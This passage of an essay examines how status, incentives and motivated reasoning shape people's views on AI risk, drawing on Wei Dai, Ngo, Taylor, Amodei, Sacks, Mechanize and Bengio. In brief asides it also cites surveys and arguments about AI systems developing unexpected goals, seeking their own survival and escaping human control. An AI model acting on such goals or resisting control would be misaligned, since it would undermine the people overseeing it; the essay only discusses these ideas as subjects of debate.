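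Wei Dai gave a different answer in *Periodically start over*, a remark that a blogger reposted in 2023. He thought that once people achieve high status in a subject, part of the mind loses interest in it. They may still defend their position now and then, but they no longer feel "a burning need to know the truth". His remedy was to join a community with a different focus and start again near the bottom. He thought this had worked for him, although he had not consciously chosen it.

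Wei Dai did later move into a very different field, trading. In February 2020, a little more than a week before the American stock market began to crash, he put about 10% of his investments into options that would pay off if American shares fell. He then traded more or less full time for a couple of years. He marked the trade's sixth anniversary in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running page of his brief comments on LessWrong. Someone asked whether the time had been well spent, since he had made little progress on decision theory meanwhile, and said that the benefits of wealth are often purely positional, meaning that they come from having more than others. Wei Dai replied that such benefits were among his provisional values. His change of field fits his theory about status, but a wish for money or a liking for markets would explain it just as well.

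### The exchange with Richard Ngo

In spring 2025 Wei Dai used status to explain much of his own intellectual life. He wrote that he had spent most of his adulthood in a "bubble-within-a-bubble", LessWrong, where people gain status by showing that others have not been careful or sceptical enough. He gave the example of his own repeated complaint that Yudkowsky and academic philosophers were overconfident. He accepted that this status game must look as absurd to outsiders as any other niche one. But he thought its players had been lucky, because it rewarded careful philosophical reasoning, and he saw no other way than such reasoning to tell whether a change in people's values was an improvement.

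Members of other groups could also say they had been lucky, so Wei Dai needs an independent reason to think that careful reasoning works.

Richard Ngo, who had worked on AI alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned whether he had one. Ngo agreed that careful reasoning was important but named other sources of moral progress, including political activism, psychology and emotional health. Wei Dai replied that none of these was what held progress up. He argued that people knew very little about what they ought to value, so their first priority should be to keep the chance to find out, and that most people did not care enough about philosophy to see this. He included a longer version of the argument written by the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ngo answered that intellectuals had often been the keenest believers in communism and other detailed systems. He also thought it very plausible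 that LessWrong's thinking about AI had done more harm than good.

Wei Dai agreed that it might have, but he and Ngo explained the damage differently. Ngo called Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, extreme psychological outliers who had heard about AI risk and acted destructively because of "trust issues and psychological neuroses". Wei Dai didn't think mental health problems were needed to explain their behavior. He thought Altman and Musk were successfully playing a game for power and status. He saw their professed distrust of Google and each other as a cover for wanting to be the hero who saves the world, and that wish as itself a cover for seeking power and status.

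Wei Dai gave a similar but milder explanation for MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI first. He believed the plan had helped inspire the current race between AI companies, by way of DeepMind's founding, and recalled warning Yudkowsky that it would probably backfire. He thought Yudkowsky was playing two games, one that rewards careful reasoning and another that rewards being heroic and saving the world, or appearing to. He did not think Yudkowsky was unusually hungry for status, and said that he himself was probably just as status-oriented.

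Ngo agreed that one could describe all three men as wanting to be heroes, but he thought the description stopped Wei Dai from asking further questions. He suspected that a very strong desire to change the world usually comes from some emotional disturbance, and that fear is the mechanism behind status-seeking and many other habits that are harmful in excess. He meant this to explain how evolution's purposes work inside a person, not to replace evolutionary explanations.

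On that reading the two accounts are compatible, since evolution might have produced a desire for status that works through fear. Their main difference is in their recommendations. Ngo thought people could become less concerned with status by dealing with their fears. Wei Dai doubted this, because the only example he had found in Ngo's essays on the subject was Ngo himself, and he asked whether anyone else could observe the change. He also thought that concern for status supports much of human morality, so reducing it widely might do harm. Neither account explains why these particular men founded AI companies when many other people who are frightened or want status do not.

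Ngo also suggested that by careful thinking Wei Dai meant something like "the thing that I, Wei Dai, ascribe my success to", when intelligence, temperament and background knowledge had probably mattered too. Wei Dai said this seemed fair, but he did not know how to improve the other factors, apart from raising human intelligence, which he supported. Ngo admitted that he resisted partly for a personal reason, since he credited his own productivity to being less careful than others and throwing out half-formed ideas. Each was therefore recommending the habit he thought had served him well, much as Sinick would have predicted. Wei Dai did not object to half-formed ideas if the people proposing them did not sound too sure, and pointed out that he had published some himself.

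Ngo more usefully asked where in history careful philosophy, or the lack of it, had made the most difference. Wei Dai listed social Darwinism, China's sudden change from monarchy to republic and the race between AI companies as harms that better reasoning might have prevented. His example of philosophy helping was the spread of moral uncertainty among AI researchers, which he thought was why so few of them proposed giving AI a single true morality. Historians could examine these arguments, although Wei Dai chose the cases himself and all of them had other causes too.

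### How anyone could test an explanation from status

The emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged while setting it up could help test Wei Dai's account of Altman and Musk. If fear of Google drove the two men, the emails should show them worrying about Google in private as well as in public, and willing to let someone else they trusted take control. If the fear was a cover, the emails should show them fighting over titles and shares, and turning down arrangements that reduced the danger but left them without a leading role. Even frank emails would not be conclusive, because the founders were also trying to win one another over, and because on Wei Dai's account almost any passage that seems sincere can be read as another layer of cover.

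Others have read the same men differently. Ngo told the physicist Stephen Hsu in an interview that Altman has both an earnest mode and a Machiavellian one. Ngo guessed that part of Musk believes in decentralisation on principle, but that the part that seeks power would win in the end. A commenter on Wei Dai's page thought that Altman's desire for power came before any sense of responsibility, but that responsibility had historically been much closer to coming first for Musk. None of them offered conclusive evidence.

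A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained more broadly that LessWrong's writers use "status" as a magic word that can explain anything. Wei Dai had said that people avoid thinking openly about status because it looks better to do things for their own sake. The critic objected that this reasoning treats both talk and silence about status as evidence that it matters, since people who don't mention it are supposedly deceiving themselves. Under probability theory, talk and silence can't both make the theory more likely. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, expects people to mention status 20% of the time, and would move to 60% if they did. If people don't mention it, the probability must fall to 47.5%, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 50%.

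Wei Dai agreed that the subject was not very scientific or well studied. He said he believed in status mainly because it explained otherwise puzzling behaviour, such as communities becoming extreme for no apparent reason. Another commenter had a simpler explanation, that moderate members leave, which makes the average more extreme. Records of who left and what they believed could help separate the two, because the pursuit of status should have made many of the remaining members more extreme, while departures could shift the average without anyone changing their views.

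Wei Dai has since repeated that talking about status generally lowers the speaker's own status, and that people therefore ignore the role status plays in morality. That may be why there is so little good evidence about that role, but it isn't a substitute for evidence.

### What Wei Dai gained from the ideas he criticised

In late 2025 Wei Dai explained his own motives more cynically than he had in 2012. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* he listed three of Yudkowsky's ideas that he thought had harmed work on AI safety: that the main plan should be a race to build Friendly AI first, that decision theory was the field's most important open philosophical problem, and that AI researchers could solve the necessary philosophy as they went along. He had argued against the first from the beginning and somewhat against the others, but "perhaps not hard enough because I personally benefitted from them". He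 was already interested in decision theory, and had found a community that treated it as central and took his ideas seriously.

In this case Wei Dai did have a personal stake. His earlier posts support part of the confession, since he repeatedly questioned MIRI's plan in 2012 and 2013, but they don't show how much harder he would have argued if he had gained nothing. One commenter still defended the race to build Friendly AI, saying that it could be a cooperative effort to get there quickly rather than ahead of others, and that people could try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. That defence could hold even if Wei Dai opposed the plan too gently.

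Wei Dai also applied the lesson to a movement that had not yet formed. The philosopher William MacAskill had proposed that effective altruists take on more of the problems that advanced AI will bring. Wei Dai thought that some of these, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power, might be impossible to solve without pausing AI development for decades. If a movement formed around solving them, its members' livelihoods and status would depend on having good solutions, so they would find it harder to agree that a pause was necessary.

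In another comment, Wei Dai reconsidered "heroic responsibility", Yudkowsky's term for taking it on oneself to make sure things turn out well. He thought this idea, or something like it, was contributing to the race between AI companies, each thinking or saying that it was trying to save the world. Heroic responsibility would even seem to oblige Altman to resist when OpenAI's board tried to fire him, if he believed the board was interfering with the mission. A sincere person with biased beliefs could do the same damage as an insincere one, so the argument does not depend on whether Altman is sincere.

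In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that he had made a significant mistake by accepting an offer from Resolution, an AI alignment organisation, without thinking much more carefully about how joining might be bad. He said that rationalists and effective altruists dislike examining how incentives and power skew their thinking, and that he had failed to allow for this himself, although he often wrote about it in the abstract. He could no longer recommend working there.

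## Charges of self-interest in the AI risk debate, and how they have fared

Unlike Ngo, who was judging his own decision, most people who suspect that incentives distort beliefs about AI are judging someone else's. They disagree about whether the incentives lead people to exaggerate the risks or downplay them.

### Predictions of early AI

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, described an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague had called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought the colleague had immediately identified the most likely explanation, and she called the wider fashion for predicting that AGI would arrive soon a scam.

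Taylor's first argument was about money, and her example was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that the Human Brain Project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, though many people already thought it a failure by 2013. Her second argument was about fear. When Japan began its Fifth Generation computing project in 1982, American companies and the Defense Department started large programmes in response. The Japanese project missed its ambitious goals, and some American computer scientists later admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get government money. Taylor heard something similar from people who said they had to build AGI first because others would build it carelessly.

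She also thought the field treated critics in a way that protected its predictions. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, some researchers agreed with him but complained that he offered no solutions. Taylor objected that a critic who has to propose another route to AGI ends up giving people another reason to expect it. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, liked much of the post but said she had taken him slightly out of context, and she added a note.

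Taylor meant that these people were engaged in motivated reasoning, and she did not think most of them were consciously lying. One commenter objected to calling motivated reasoning a scam. He expected she would be offended if he called her post a scam and then explained that he only meant she had biases like everyone else. He also pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, so business incentives did not explain their views. Someone answered that non-profits and universities have their own reason to exaggerate, because a technology with great opportunities and great risks makes their advice more valuable.

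The same commenter thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. As evidence of such a bias, another commenter said that researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after inflated promises, feared another collapse and thought distant dates more respectable, and that several of the field's best-known scientists had said publicly that AGI was far away. In a later discussion of a forecast made at Open Philanthropy, one reader had assumed that people chose early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but was persuaded that the bias had run the other way. The critic who had raised the possibility of social pressure in that discussion admitted that this possibility was worryingly hard to test.

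The incentives Taylor described were real, but so were the opposite ones, and she had no measure of how much either had changed anyone's estimate. Someone in the thread suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their confidence came from reasons they were withholding, which would at least have helped with the secrecy.

Another participant said six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that its boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right about the direction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked more systematically by scoring 18 months of AI forecasts. Almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and the superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it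 was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

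The leaders' error did favour their interests, as Taylor would have expected. But anyone who had ignored them for that reason and listened to the superforecasters would have done worse. Company leaders see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, and this knowledge evidently improved their forecasts more than any bias from their incentives harmed them.

This is only indirect evidence about Taylor's charge. Todd scored recent forecasts over short periods, while a 20-year prediction made in 2019 has more than a decade left. The forecasts were also about what AI can do and how much revenue it generates, and someone could predict both correctly and still be badly wrong about whether AI is dangerous.

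### Warnings and favourable rules

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of AI's dangers and asked for regulation for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to make AI more capable at a slower rate. He acknowledged that his advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it obvious regulatory capture.

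*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that compliance is a fixed cost, which a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and half of revenue for a startup with $40 million.

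People with quite different politics have also been suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

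Amodei's answer is partly biographical. He came to AI from biology in 2014, hoping to speed up medical research, and was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he had a company to protect. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was sometimes true, but that at other times the company had not done the right thing or had been forced into it.

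A better way to judge the charge is to look at who would bear the cost of each provision:

| Provision | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside companies | Mostly fixed costs, so easier for large firms to bear |
| Government power to block a model's release, training or internal use | Falls hardest on whoever has the strongest models |
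| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next | Costs the leading firms most, since they gain most from using such models |
| States stay free to go further in most areas | More sets of rules to follow, which is awkward for any national business |
| Companies remain liable for harm caused by carelessness | Gives large firms more to lose |

The first row supports Sacks if the rules reach small firms. Amodei proposes them for frontier companies, those with the most advanced models, so whether they reach small firms depends largely on how the law defines the frontier. In October Sacks had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft counted a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Sacks warned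 that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies.

The objection to a fixed number is sound. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today will cost $10 million in six years, and rules meant for the largest companies will apply to firms that could never have afforded the run at today's price. But legislators can raise the number over time, or limit the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On that point he and Amodei are much closer than the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests.

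The last two rows are harder to explain as capture. A company that only wanted convenient rules would presumably ask for a single federal law that overrode state laws and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a minimum and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals, whereas Amodei wants both. One weakness of liability alone is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a firm worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the firm has too little reason to prevent the rest.

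Anthropic would still benefit from the proposals. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a leading company would want from a slowdown. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, also calls for frontier developers to set up channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Such reporting might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and it would also protect Anthropic's product.

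Voluntary sacrifices could be better evidence of motives than proposals, if they were large enough. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI, and delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of such steps using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, continuing the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, compared with about two months for the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. The six-week delay, during which other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought the real figure was slightly higher.

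These median estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic has not yet given up very much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A sincere company afraid of losing its lead and a cynical one trying to look responsible might both make an offer of that size, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

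Proof that Anthropic wanted favourable rules would not settle whether the danger is real, for the reasons Klement gave about motives in general. Sacks addressed that question separately in September, when he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was becoming a panic. He would need evidence about AI systems to support this claim, and Anthropic's business interests do not provide it.

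### Pay, position and reassurance

Some critics accuse the same company of playing down the danger. Amodei's position is that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei "has to take this position" because no other would justify building the technology at the front of the race. Lifland also disagreed with Amodei's optimism. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China would last, and so would probably require an international agreement.

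A company could be guilty of both charges, even though they sound contradictory. The most convenient belief for a leading AI developer is that AI is dangerous enough to need rules but safe enough for that developer to keep building it. Amodei believes roughly this, but the belief's convenience does not show how he arrived at it. It is a moderate position between two extremes, and someone with no shares in any AI company might hold it too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be easier to assess if he had said what evidence would change his mind.

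VandeHei and Allen, citing a colleague's reporting, wrote that many staff at the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now think the strongest models they have built are too dangerous to release, and that some would like to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting. So pay and position do not reliably prevent alarm, although they may still reduce it. Both companies also attract people who were already worried about AI, and without knowing how worried these employees would have been elsewhere, nobody can tell how the job has affected their views.

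Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that wants AI to automate work throughout the economy, so they have an obvious commercial reason to dismiss predictions of doom. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) answered critics who had told them their work would destroy the world. It argued against a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares AI training with evolution. Evolution gave humans desires that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI equally unexpected goals. Barnett and colleagues replied that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, which in their view makes the results much more predictable. They also complained that the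 book's theory made no predictions that anyone could test on today's systems.

When somebody posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter detected "bad blood" and compared it to meat eaters attacking vegans out of irritation. Another blamed Yudkowsky's habit of insulting people who disagree with him. Neither addressed the argument about evolution, but a third commenter did. This commenter argued that developers may be able to alter every connection in a neural network, but they do it with a simple rule and a rough measure of success, so their control is much less fine than Barnett and colleagues suppose. A rule that simple would fit easily into DNA. The strength of this reply doesn't depend on whether Mechanize stands to profit.

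### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has accused himself of convenient reassurance. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how he came to worry in 2023 about a field he had worked in since 1986. He had earlier read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warned that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but did not absorb what it meant for his own career, and he kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

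When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and now put it at 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. He also concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this painful to accept, because most people want to believe that their work does good, and he thought human nature would lead them to dismiss the idea or look for comforting arguments.

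Unlike the explanation Wei Dai gave in 2012, Bengio's involves a personal stake. His career and his sense of his own worth depended on AI being good for the world, and he avoided an argument he had already met, which makes this motivated reasoning in the full sense. Both men still drew a modest lesson from their mistakes. Bengio thought biases were probably still affecting him after he changed his mind, and he asked people with strong opinions on either side to look for the feelings behind their certainty.

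Bengio's account does not show how much of his earlier calm was due to those feelings. He also had ordinary reasons to be calm, since the systems in his laboratory were feeble and most of his colleagues thought human-level AI was remote. ChatGPT was new evidence, and a researcher with no emotional investment might have changed their mind at the same time. Bengio also gave this account after changing his mind, which may have made his old reasons look weaker to him than they had at the time.

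Personal motives could also influence Bengio's new position. He has written about his young grandchild, and fear for a child could lead someone to overestimate a danger as easily as pride in their work could lead them to underestimate it. In 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI away from commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, both longtime supporters of work on AI risk. Bengio therefore has a rival approach to promote, much like the critics of Friendly AI in 2012.

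In October 2026 Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. If his own history is a guide, employees whose income, friends and self-respect all depend on a company will find it hard to conclude that the company is doing harm, and leaving removes that pressure. But leaving also removes people who might have objected from inside the company, and when the most worried people go, those who remain will be less worried on average.

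Amodei's November essay makes a case for staying, though he did not write it as an answer to Bengio. He argues that a company known for careful practices attracts good staff and so pushes its competitors to copy it. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided them, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz liked this but objected that candidates may name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of what attracts people. Records of which practices rivals adopted, and when, would be better evidence than what new recruits say.

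### What studies of disagreement have found

Researchers have also directly studied why informed people disagree about AI risk. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out what divided them. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

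Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether, within the next thousand years, AI would have severe effects on humanity such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

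Misunderstanding probably was not the main cause of the disagreement, since it should have shrunk once the groups had talked at length. The thousand-year answers suggest that much of the dispute is about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong. Motives might still have played a part. People who have built careers on AI risk have reasons to think it large, and superforecasters may be attached to the cautious habits that made their reputations. But the groups also differed in knowledge and forecasting methods, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences from those of motive.

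In a 2025 paper, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance might explain their lack of concern, but people who dismiss a subject also have little reason to read about it.

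The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024 and published the results in 2025. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap could exist because working for a company makes people judge it more kindly, but it could also exist because people who distrust companies stay in universities, or because company staff know more about the precautions their employers take. The question also asked about trust in companies, not the chance of a catastrophe.

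None of these studies isolates motive. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates before, during and after their time at a company, and compare them with similar applicants who were narrowly rejected. If both groups began with the same views and those who were hired became less worried, the job would be the likely cause. Researchers would still have to find out whether the new staff had been swayed by their salaries or had learned something reassuring.
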